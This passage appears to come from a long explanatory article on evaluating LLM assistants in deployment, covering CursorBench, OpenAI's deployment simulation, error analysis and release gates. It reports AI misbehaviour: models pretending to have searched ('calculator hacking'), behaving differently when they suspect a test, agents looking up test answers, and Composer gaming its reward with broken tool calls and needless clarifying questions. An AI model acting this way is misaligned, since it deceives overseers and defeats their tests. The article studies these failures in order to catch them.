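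Past tests can validate a proxy only for changes like the ones the team has already made. None of the five changes in the table made the assistant refuse refunds more firmly. Such a change can raise the resolved rate while driving customers away, and the team couldn't tell from the shop's records that the proxy had stopped working.

### Cursor's combination of offline and live tests

In a March 11, 2026 post called *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, described how it compares offline and live results. The company had come to distrust public benchmarks. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that public benchmark scores often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 74.9%, a much smaller gap than on tests with a wider range of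 tasks. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional customer story, a Cursor engineer says that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models.

Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' work. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave the agent. Each request becomes a task, with the finished code as a reference answer. An AI agent grades the results and can accept solutions that differ from the reference. Cursor replaces or adds tasks every two or three months.

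The tasks have short descriptions but require large changes to the code. The median description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench. One task consists of a pasted error report and the word "fix". In another, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to use the code and logs full of unrelated warnings to trace the fault to a separate tool that translates the code before it runs.

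These tasks resemble live requests much more closely than public benchmarks do, but they come from Cursor's engineers, not its customers. Because the tool starts from finished code, it will also tend to miss requests that the engineer gave up on. The shop would make the same mistake if it built its suite only from conversations that ended in a refund.

The March post also compared CursorBench with live measurements. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (Heloir Yan, 2026) describes a chart where CursorBench's ranking of models matches the live results more closely than public rankings do. This is better evidence than most benchmarks have, because few benchmark makers also run a product. However, the chart compares only a few models. Unless Cursor assigned models to developers at random, the live results also reflect which developers chose each model and what they used it for.

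Cursor does run randomised tests on changes to the software around the model. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the company uses CursorBench for a quick reading of quality, then compares versions in A/B tests. One live measure is the "keep rate", the share of the agent's code still in the user's files after a fixed time. Another comes from a language model that reads each user's next message. Moving on to a new feature suggests that the agent succeeded, while pasting in an error report suggests that it didn't. In one test, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long sessions and found a negligible difference in quality, so it dropped the idea. The shop's equivalent of the keep rate might be the share of refund decisions that staff don't later reverse.

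CursorBench, Cursor's benchmark, had reached version 4.1 by early December 2026. Version 3.0 covered editing, reorganising and fixing code, and later versions added planning, code review, following instructions and long tasks such as managing running jobs. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4% at an average cost of $10.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% at $48.11 per task on its highest setting and 53.4% at $4.26 on its lowest. Composer 2, Cursor's own model, also scored 61.3% in March, but on an earlier version of the test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

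The main objection to CursorBench is that nobody outside Cursor can reproduce it. The tasks come from private code, which keeps them out of other companies' training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks or the grading. Even Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the scores. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5, a later Cursor model, as a rival to leading models at a fraction of the price.

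A high CursorBench score may also show only that a model works well with Cursor's software. *Position* (2026) argues that coding benchmarks in general give a whole system one score, which doesn't show how much the model, its tools or its environment contributed. This matters little for Cursor, because its customers use the whole system, but it makes CursorBench much less useful to someone choosing a model for a different product.

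### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A team can make its test cases resemble live traffic even more closely by using the traffic itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

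1. The team takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each, it keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Graders measure how often each known kind occurs, and the team records these rates as its forecast.
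5. After release, the team runs the same graders on live traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

The shop could cut the kettle conversation just after the customer asks for a refund and have the new version continue from there. The test would then use a real customer's wording, spelling mistakes and omissions instead of a simulated customer's.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about a tool's results. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

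The researchers also checked whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. These prompts cover only nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

| Size of the real change | Simulation got the direction right | Challenging prompts got it right |
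|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The 92% is impressive, but it makes the simulation look better than it should for two reasons. First, half of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed were in extremism, where those prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a direction. Without that category, the simulation would get nine out of ten right and the challenging prompts seven out of ten. Second, a team can't know before a release which changes will be large, only which ones the simulation predicts will be large. By the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those, which is still useful for deciding what to investigate before a release.

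The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 did less well against the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66; a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an improvement). Many rates had barely changed, so assuming no change was hard to beat. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

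OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, or filed in advance. Williams and colleagues explain that they filed the first forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on April 20. They hadn't yet looked at the live results, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit, but a real release decision would have required the final forecasts before the release. After seeing the results, the researchers also corrected two errors that had both made the simulation look better than it was.

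The method would be most useful to the shop for catching a large increase in a known problem. If a new version raised wrong refunds from 0.5% to 0.6% of conversations, the shop would need an A/B test to detect the change, because it would be smaller than the simulation's typical error and OpenAI's results on small changes were close to chance.

The method also doesn't show that the grader gives high scores to answers that meet users' needs, since OpenAI used the same graders before and after release. The shop would still have to compare the grader's scores with human ratings.

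### Why the forecasts go wrong

A forecast can be wrong because users start asking different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's live conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulation and the real product caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

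The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors came mainly from a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that ran the simulation and the software that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make any alarming forecast harder to trust, because the forecast could result from a fault in the simulation.

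Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding a new problem. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before the model's release. But this was a single, fairly common problem, and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a sample from many months. For example, a shop preparing a January release should probably not replay conversations from July.

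The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's early estimates, but it might matter more for a support assistant. If a new version asks one unnecessary question in every reply, each reply could look reasonable on its own, but together they could exhaust the customer.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If the shop replayed fewer conversations, it could also miss failures that are much more common. Teams still need tests that deliberately provoke rare but serious failures.

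### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. If the shop let a candidate version continue the kettle conversation with the real payment system, the model might issue a second refund. If the shop used a dummy system that always worked, the replay wouldn't reproduce the time-out that caused the original failure.

OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with another language model. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, in which GPT-5.5 continued work that GPT-5.4 had begun. The simulator had the original session, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same request, and repeat any failures. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

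The researchers tested the simulation's realism by showing a language model a real continuation and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the model wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the model that judged it, so the result may not carry over to a different judge. In a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

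The shop's assistant has only a few tools, so a simpler approach would be to record every response from the payment system and replay it whenever the new version makes the same call. The shop would need a simulator only when the new version does something different, such as retrying the refund after the time-out.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, which is only modestly better than chance.

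Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within a factor of roughly three on average, but some errors were far larger. They judged six of their categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and the errors in those were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it gives a model few chances to lie about them. A company with no traffic yet for its new support assistant would have the same problem if it used public conversations to test how the assistant handles refunds.

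### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly representative set of test cases can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion "evaluation awareness". A model that checks refunds carefully only when it suspects a test would pass the pre-release tests and then handle real customers' refunds less carefully.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognizes that it is being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend), and searched that reasoning for any mention of human oversight. The table compares live traffic, simulated traffic and six groups of ordinary tests.

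| Sign of evaluation awareness | Live traffic | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning mentions oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The model mistook 5.4% of live conversations for tests. Many of these came from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulation's rate was about the same, at 5.1%, so the model was no more likely to take a replayed conversation for a test than a real one. It recognised the ordinary tests mainly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

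A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. On the competition mathematics benchmark, for instance, the model could identify almost every question as a test, but its reasoning mentioned oversight in only 1.5% of cases. The risk that a model will behave differently is greater in tests of honesty or obedience, where it can improve its score by behaving well only during the test.

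Some of these tests often led the model to suspect that it was being tested. In one called "Sabotage safety eval", Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in about 44% of cases. This does not show that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test, but its good behaviour in those cases is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

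The shop can check its own suite for this problem. Its invented customers may all be called "Test User", live at the same address and order one item. The shop could run the same refund cases with these details and with realistic ones, then compare the error rates. If the assistant makes more mistakes with the realistic customers, the suite has been overstating the assistant's quality.

### Answers that depend on the user

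An assistant can also behave differently in use because it has information about the user. Most offline tests send each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) argue in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that these tests miss how people use chatbots, which may draw on a user's past chats and saved preferences. They had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users put benchmark questions to the chatbots in their own accounts, and compared the answers with those from standard offline tests. The same question could get markedly different answers depending on who asked it.

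Some of this variation would occur even without personalisation, because a model's answers vary between runs. To measure the effect of personalisation, a team should ask each question several times in each account and check whether answers differ more between accounts than within them.

Suppose the shop lets its assistant see each customer's last ten conversations. A customer who once complained about slow refunds might get a more generous answer than the policy allows, while the test customers, who have no history, all get the correct one. The offline score would be accurate for new customers but too high for returning ones. The shop could add realistic histories to its test cases, or include each customer's stored history when it replays a conversation. It should also report results separately for new and returning customers.

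## Turning live failures into tests and release decisions

A test suite keeps resembling live traffic only if the team keeps adding live failures to it. Suppose the shop's assistant often promises refunds it never issues, as it did for the cracked kettle, and the shop hasn't yet set up the database check that would reveal this. All the shop's numbers in this example are invented.

### Noticing the problem

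In a normal week, about 40 customers ask the shop where a promised refund is. This week 90 do, far more than chance would explain. The LLM judge's scores haven't changed, because its input includes only the messages, which are polite and agree with the returns policy.

The fault may not lie with the assistant. Microsoft (2026), in *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry*, advises teams to check first whether a tool is failing, whether customers are asking for different things, and whether someone has changed the grader. At the shop, refund requests are at their normal level, but the payment system is timing out three times as often as before. In such a case, Microsoft advises repairing the tool before tuning the agent. The shop should do that, but a repair alone would only bring complaints back down to about 40 a week. The assistant would still treat a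 time-out as a success, so the problem would return with the next outage.

The shop should also pay the customers it owes without waiting for the analysis. It has to check each payment first, because a request that timed out may still have gone through.

### Reading, grouping and counting

The support manager now does an **error analysis**, which means reading traces, writing notes on what went wrong, grouping the notes into types of failure and counting each type. The manager reads 70 conversations with customers who later asked about a missing refund, and 30 conversations about refunds chosen at random. The notes are informal, such as "says the money is on its way, but the payment timed out" or "passed to staff, nobody answered for four days".

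Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, because later ones are often caused by it. They also recommend recording anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't at fault, and not looking for causes until the team has decided which problems to fix. In their experience, this produces better notes and lets people read more traces.

| Type of failure | Traces | What it needs |
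|---|---|---|
| Promised a refund that was never issued | 55 | A change to how the assistant confirms refunds |
| Issued the refund but gave no date | 19 | A sentence in the prompt |
| Passed to staff, who were slow to answer | 7 | More staff or better alerts |
| Refunded to the wrong card | 3 | A check in code |
| No failure | 16 | – |

The manager calls the largest group "unissued refund promise" and defines it as cases where the assistant says that a refund has been issued or is on its way, but none appears in the payments database within an hour. A reply that promises a refund once the kettle arrives doesn't count. A vaguer name, such as "bad refund message", would also have covered the missing dates, which are much easier to fix.

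A team can also count failures by where they occur. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2*, a newsletter article, suggests finding the step that most often produces a much worse result than a person would. Husain and Shankar use a table that counts failures by the last step that worked and the first that failed. In one of their examples, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, but only two between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. At the shop, 47 of the 55 false promises followed a time-out, and the other eight came after the payment system required staff approval. The developers can therefore concentrate on how the assistant handles the payment system's responses rather than how it identifies customers and finds orders.

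### How much to read, and what AI can take over

For each full review, Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 30 traces unaided, then continuing to about 100 with an AI agent's help. Between reviews, they suggest reading 10 to 20 unusual traces a week, such as very long ones or ones with many repeated attempts. An incident or a sudden rise in complaints always calls for a new full review. A new product needs one every week until its failures stop changing, while a mature one may need one only every month. In their own projects, they have spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, most of it on understanding failures.

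In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) complain that evaluation tools push teams towards generic measures and full automation before anyone has looked at the data. They do use AI, however. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes software in which a person writes the notes while an agent updates the list of failure types, searches earlier traces for each new type and chooses what the person should read next.

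Their current advice divides the work like this:

| AI can help with | People should do |
|---|---|
| Proposing groups, once a person has annotated 30 to 50 traces | The first reading of traces |
| Suggesting which known failure types fit a new trace | Checking and correcting the groups |
| Proposing changes to the prompt | Verifying every label used to test a judge |
| Looking for patterns in the labels | Finding the root cause |

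For example, a model might group complaints about "lag" with other performance issues, so the team would never learn that many users find the product slow. It might also group "crashes after login" with "slow login" because both mention logging in, even though they need different fixes.

The argument is convincing on deciding what counts as a failure, because that depends on what the company wants, and people often work that out only by reading outputs. It is weaker on finding root causes. Husain and Shankar say that only human review will catch a bug that appears when users paste data from Excel, yet they recommend using models to discover that complaints about lag triple at peak hours, which is a very similar pattern. An agent that can search the shop's logs might well connect the false promises with the time-outs before the manager does. The advice comes from working with more than 50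 companies, and they don't cite a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

### Estimating how common the failure is

The manager's 100 traces came mostly from customers who had complained, so they can't be used to estimate the overall rate. The shop instead writes code to find every conversation in which the assistant mentioned a refund but none appeared within an hour. The code finds 1,500 in a week, most of them harmless because the assistant was only explaining the policy or refusing a request.

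People read a random 300 of the 1,500 and find 24 false promises, or 8%. The estimate for the week is therefore 120, plus or minus about 40. That is only 0.12% of all conversations, but each false promise leaves a customer waiting for money they won't get. The estimate misses any promise that the code doesn't recognise, such as "you'll be reimbursed", so the shop also checks its weekly random sample for such wording.

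### Which failures need an automated grader

Many failures need no automated grader. Husain and Shankar point out that teams often discover they never told the model what they wanted, in which case they should change the prompt first. If the problem persists and code can detect it, a code check usually takes little enough work to be worth adding. Husain and Shankar would build an LLM judge only for a failure the team expects to work on repeatedly, because a judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance.

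By this rule, the shop adds a sentence about dates to the prompt and writes a simple check that refund messages contain a date. Code can also check whether a refund went to the card used for the purchase. False promises are harder to detect and may require a judge, because customers and assistants can refer to a refund in many ways. The developers should therefore look for a fix that makes false promises easy for code to detect.

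Husain and Shankar advise against writing graders for failures that nobody has seen, except where the requirement is obvious in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. They suggest that a team worried about a serious failure that hasn't happened yet should first provoke it at least once. This is sensible for most faults, but a shop whose software can issue refunds should test for double refunds before one happens.

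### From a trace to test cases

A test should be as simple as possible while still reproducing the failure. The developers first try one message, "My kettle arrived cracked, I'd like a refund", with a dummy payment system that times out. The assistant makes the same false promise, so the fault doesn't depend on a long conversation. When a failure does depend on earlier messages, Husain and Shankar recommend keeping the real conversation up to the last message and testing what the assistant does next.

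One case isn't enough, because developers could fix it without fixing the general problem. The shop writes 40 cases, each from a different customer's conversation. In 24 of them, the payment system times out or asks for approval. In some of these, the refund goes through late, so an assistant that tries again will refund the customer twice. In the other 16, the payment works and the assistant must say so, which catches a version that never confirms a refund.

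Code grades each step separately. Husain and Shankar describe the same approach for cancelling an order. They check that the agent chose the right tool, passed the right order number, received a successful response and changed the order's status before telling the customer. They also check that the customer approved the cancellation, because an agent can correctly carry out an action that nobody requested.

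The developers may look at half of the payment-failure cases while they work. The other 12 stay hidden until they have a candidate. The shop runs every case five times and counts it as passed only if all five runs succeed:

| Version | Payment fails, visible (12) | Payment fails, hidden (12) | Payment works (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| New prompt | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Confirmation sent by code | 12 | 12 | 16 |

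The new prompt looks perfect on the visible cases because the developers revised it a dozen times and included examples copied from those cases. It does worse on the hidden cases, where the assistant gives in when a customer asks "so it's definitely coming?" The new prompt has also made the assistant too cautious, so the assistant sometimes sends customers to staff after a successful refund.

The developers therefore change the software instead, so that code sends a standard confirmation only after the payment system reports success. This version passes every test, and code can easily check the standard message against the database. However, the hidden cases have now influenced the choice of fix, so the shop should replace them with new cases from the next week's false promises.

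### Writing a release gate

The shop's release gate has to combine tests, human ratings and live results. The most important decision is which results can stop a release and which only help people judge it:

| Evidence | Blocks the release | Only informs the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks on offline cases | Any false refund promise, wrong payment or skipped identity check | Length of replies |
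| Regression suite | A newly failed case that fails again when rerun | – |
| Capability suite | – | Pass rate on tasks the assistant can't yet do reliably |
| Calibrated LLM judge | Clearly more misstatements of policy than in the current version | Tone |
| Human ratings | A serious new type of failure, confirmed by the support manager | Preference between two styles |
| A/B test | A possible fall of more than one point in resolved conversations | Share of thumbs-up |

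For the A/B test, "possible" means that the confidence interval includes a fall of that size.

A single average would hide the difference between the two columns. Suppose the shop weights correct refunds at 30%, tone at 30%, speed at 20% and format at 20%. The current version scores 99, 80, 90 and 90, an average of 89.7. A new version scores 97, 92, 92 and 90, an average of 93.1. The average rises by 3.4 points even though wrong refunds triple from 1% to 3%.

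Husain and Shankar prefer a "pass-all" rate, the share of cases that pass every check. With this measure, a warm tone can't make up for a wrong refund. But the rate falls quickly as a team adds checks. If an assistant passes each of ten independent checks 98% of the time, its pass-all rate is only 82%. The rate also counts a formatting error as heavily as an unpaid refund. They suggest reporting one pass-all rate for checks that should block a release and another for checks whose failure the team can tolerate.

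Code can enforce the blocking rules, but a person has to be responsible for the rest of the decision. At the shop, the support manager decides whether a disputed case is really a failure, and a release manager who didn't write the change weighs the other results. If the release manager waives a blocking rule, the reason is recorded. A Microsoft tutorial divides the work similarly. Automated tests run before promotion, a critical regression stops the change, and a person reviews the evidence and makes the final decision.

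The gate protects customers only if they get the version that passed it. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) recommends recording the version in use before creating a candidate, testing that exact candidate, approving it and then observing the results. It also calls for proof that users in every region receive the release that was tested. If the shop edited the prompt at the last minute, it would have to run the suite again.

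### Rolling out the fix

The shop also decides in advance when to withdraw the new version. It will withdraw it automatically if a code check detects a double refund, or if a sequential test shows more tool errors than in the old version. If the judge's tone score falls, the system alerts the release manager instead, because the score may be wrong.

Withdrawing this fix would bring back an assistant known to make false promises. The shop therefore releases the fix separately from a new greeting and a cheaper model that were ready at the same time. If either of those causes trouble, the shop can withdraw it and keep the fix.

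In the first week, a random 10% of customers get the new version. The old version would have made about 12 false promises to a group of this size, and the new version makes one. In the second week, the two groups are the same size. That Wednesday morning, the payment company repairs its system, and time-outs return to normal. Reviewers who don't know which version wrote each reply find 31 false promises from the old version that week and two from the new one.

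The old version would have made about 60 false promises that week if the payment system had not changed, so roughly half of them disappeared without any change to the assistant. If the shop had released the fix to everyone, without a comparison group, and compared the results with the previous month's, it would have credited the fix with a reduction that the payment company caused.

In the first week after the full release, the assistant makes three false promises across all 100,000 conversations, compared with about 40 in a normal week with the old version. Only 16 customers ask about a missing refund, well below the usual 40, so the same fault had caused many of the complaints the shop had considered normal. The three remaining cases, in which the assistant wrote its own promise before calling the refund tool, become the next test cases.

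### Microsoft Foundry's closed loop

Microsoft documents a similar process for Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. Its post of November 6, 2026 describes these steps:

1. A schedule or an alert starts a cycle, which reads recent quality scores and error counts and checks for newly approved models.
2. If the agent seems to be at fault, or a new model is due for evaluation, the software samples recent traces into a dataset and people review the labels.
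3. A program called Agent Optimizer tries different instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models, using separate training and validation data.
4. The release software prepares the chosen candidate as a proposed code change, and an engineer reviews it.
5. The candidate has to pass a regression suite kept out of the optimisation.
6. After promotion, the new version becomes the baseline for the next cycle.

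The team sets one target, such as better results on a failing type of task or a lower cost, and treats everything else as a requirement. If the target is better quality, a candidate must keep its scores on other tasks, pass all critical checks and stay within limits on cost and response time. This avoids the problem with averages, because the optimiser can't offset a critical failure with a gain elsewhere.

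The customer's team that builds the agent still has to do much of the difficult work. It must supply the reviewed labels, a safe test version of the agent's tools, the release rules and the software that sends some users to the new version. Foundry's sampling filters out repetitive messages, so the resulting dataset is varied and useful for building tests, but it can't be used to estimate how common a failure is.

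Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements*, published on November 23, 2026, describes a more automated version. A model looks for recurring problems in recorded traces, and a developer selects the ones to fix. The software then reruns those conversations with a simulated user and the unchanged agent. If the agent no longer fails, the case can't count in favour of a new version. For example, if ten of the shop's 30 selected failures disappeared when it reran the old assistant, a candidate's success on those ten wouldn't show that it was better.

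When there is enough data, the software splits failures into training and validation groups that share no source conversations. Otherwise, it uses the same failures for both and reports this limitation. Microsoft warns developers not to assume that "evaluated" means independently tested. It also warns that these test runs use the agent's real tools. If the shop connected its live payment system, running 40 refund cases five times for each of ten candidates could issue up to 2,000 real refunds, even if the shop rejected every candidate.

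InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported that the software that finds problems is generally available, while the optimiser and the training options are still in preview. These are the vendor's own descriptions, and they don't establish that agents improved this way serve customers better. Husain and Shankar recommend that a person read the traces before problems are proposed, but in the automated version a model proposes them first. Microsoft says that the software's findings are leads, not proof, and that the owner should read the linked conversations. But a developer who reads only those conversations won't find problems the model missed.

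### How the loop can mislead

A team can write tests only for failures it has found. Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights* (2026) describes a fictional AI travel agent that passed every test before launch. Users then asked about carry-on bags and trips to several cities, which the tests didn't cover. Adding those cases closes only the gaps the team found. The shop's false promises were easy to notice because customers wanted their money, but a customer who received $10 too much would probably stay silent.

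A random sample of live traces is the best protection, and the shop can also use it to measure the gap in its tests. Suppose reviewers find 12 failures in this week's sample, and five belong to types that have no test. If that share stays high from month to month, the suite is not keeping up with live failures, even if its pass rate is high.

**Prompts tuned to the suite.** The new refund prompt fitted the visible cases too closely because developers had copied from them. A team can also overfit without reading the cases, by trying many versions and keeping the best. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true pass rate of 90%, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The best of the 20 will score about 92.4% on average, then drop back to about 90% on new cases. An automated optimiser makes this worse because it can try hundreds of versions overnight. Husain and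 Shankar add that optimisers can improve a prompt only on failures the team already measures.

Hidden cases reveal the problem as long as developers don't keep consulting them. The shop could run them only on release candidates, report only the total to developers, and replace the cases every few months. All cases from one customer should go into the same half, or the hidden half will contain near copies of visible cases.

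Models can also find test answers by themselves. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that during training, agents searched a project's change history for finished solutions and looked online for copies of public tests. Cursor removed the history and restricted which websites the agents could reach. It also keeps the private code behind CursorBench out of its models' training.

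**Stale cases.** Every fixed failure adds cases to the suite, which becomes slow, expensive and partly wrong if none are ever removed. Husain and Shankar would run a grader less often, or retire it, once everything passes it, starting with expensive LLM judges. But a regression case is supposed to pass, so a perfect record alone is a poor reason to delete it. Husain and Shankar would still run a cheap code check on every change even if it always passes, and an expensive judge that checks for confidential disclosures before each release, because that failure would be so serious. Robinson suggests replacing a benchmark when the leading models' scores cluster around 90%, which suits a test for comparing models but not one for catching old bugs.

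The shop can record which returns policy each test case assumes, so that it can find and review the affected cases when a policy changes. It should also number each version of the test suite. After adding 40 hard cases, it can't compare the new score with last month's, but it can run both the current assistant and the candidate on the new version and compare their scores.

**Private data in tests.** A trace kept for a month and open to a few people can become a test case that lasts for years and goes to every developer and outside supplier. Microsoft's post on external agents advises deciding before launch what message content to record, who can see it, how long to keep it and whether to redact it. Foundry removes private content by default when it turns traces into a dataset.

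For the kettle case, the shop needs the customer's permission to use the conversation for testing. It then replaces the customer's name, address and order number, but keeps the price, the spelling mistakes and the number of days since delivery. It runs the altered case on the old assistant to check that the assistant still makes the false promise. If it doesn't, the editing has removed a detail that contributed to the failure. The shop also keeps a protected record of which conversation each case came from, so it can delete the case if the customer withdraws permission.

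### Measuring with live feedback and training on it

So far, the shop has used live feedback to find and measure failures, and people have decided what to change. A company can also train the model directly on this feedback. On September 12, 2025, Cursor announced that it had done this with Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

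Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method, a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

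0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further edits it could lead to.

The method needs users' reactions to the model's current behaviour, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor plenty of data.

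The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, people accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming. The improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones. If the old accept rate was 30%, for example, 100 suggestions would have produced 30 acceptances and 70 rejections. The new model would make 79 suggestions, with about 30 acceptances and 49 rejections. This was Cursor's aim, and it helps programmers who find bad suggestions distracting.

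The higher accept rate is still weak evidence that the suggested code is better. Acceptances were a rough but separate sign of quality before the training, but a rise afterwards shows mainly that the training worked. The rate would also rise if the model learned to offer only short, obvious edits, or code that looks right but contains a subtle bug. To tell whether the code is better, a team needs a measure that wasn't part of the reward, such as whether the code passes tests the model never saw.

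Cursor later found such gaps between the reward and the behavior it wanted. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe similar training for Composer, the company's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

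Cursor can release a new Composer version as often as every five hours, after checking it on CursorBench and other offline suites. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused these changes. But the training reward was also based on edits and user reactions, so these two measures are a less independent check than the offline suites.

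If the shop trained its assistant on thumbs-up ratings, it would have to stop using those ratings as evidence for a release. Keeping some customers' ratings out of the training wouldn't fix this, as with the search raters' scores. The shop could still rely on payment records, repeat contacts and human raters whose scores hadn't been used in the training.

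## Releases that passed the checks and still failed

Teams put several checks into a release gate because each check misses some failures. Anthropic compares the checks to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from safety engineering, in which a failure that slips through a hole in one slice should be stopped by the next. This works only if the checks miss different failures. In three incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic later described in detail, several checks missed the same failure.

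### How much protection layers give

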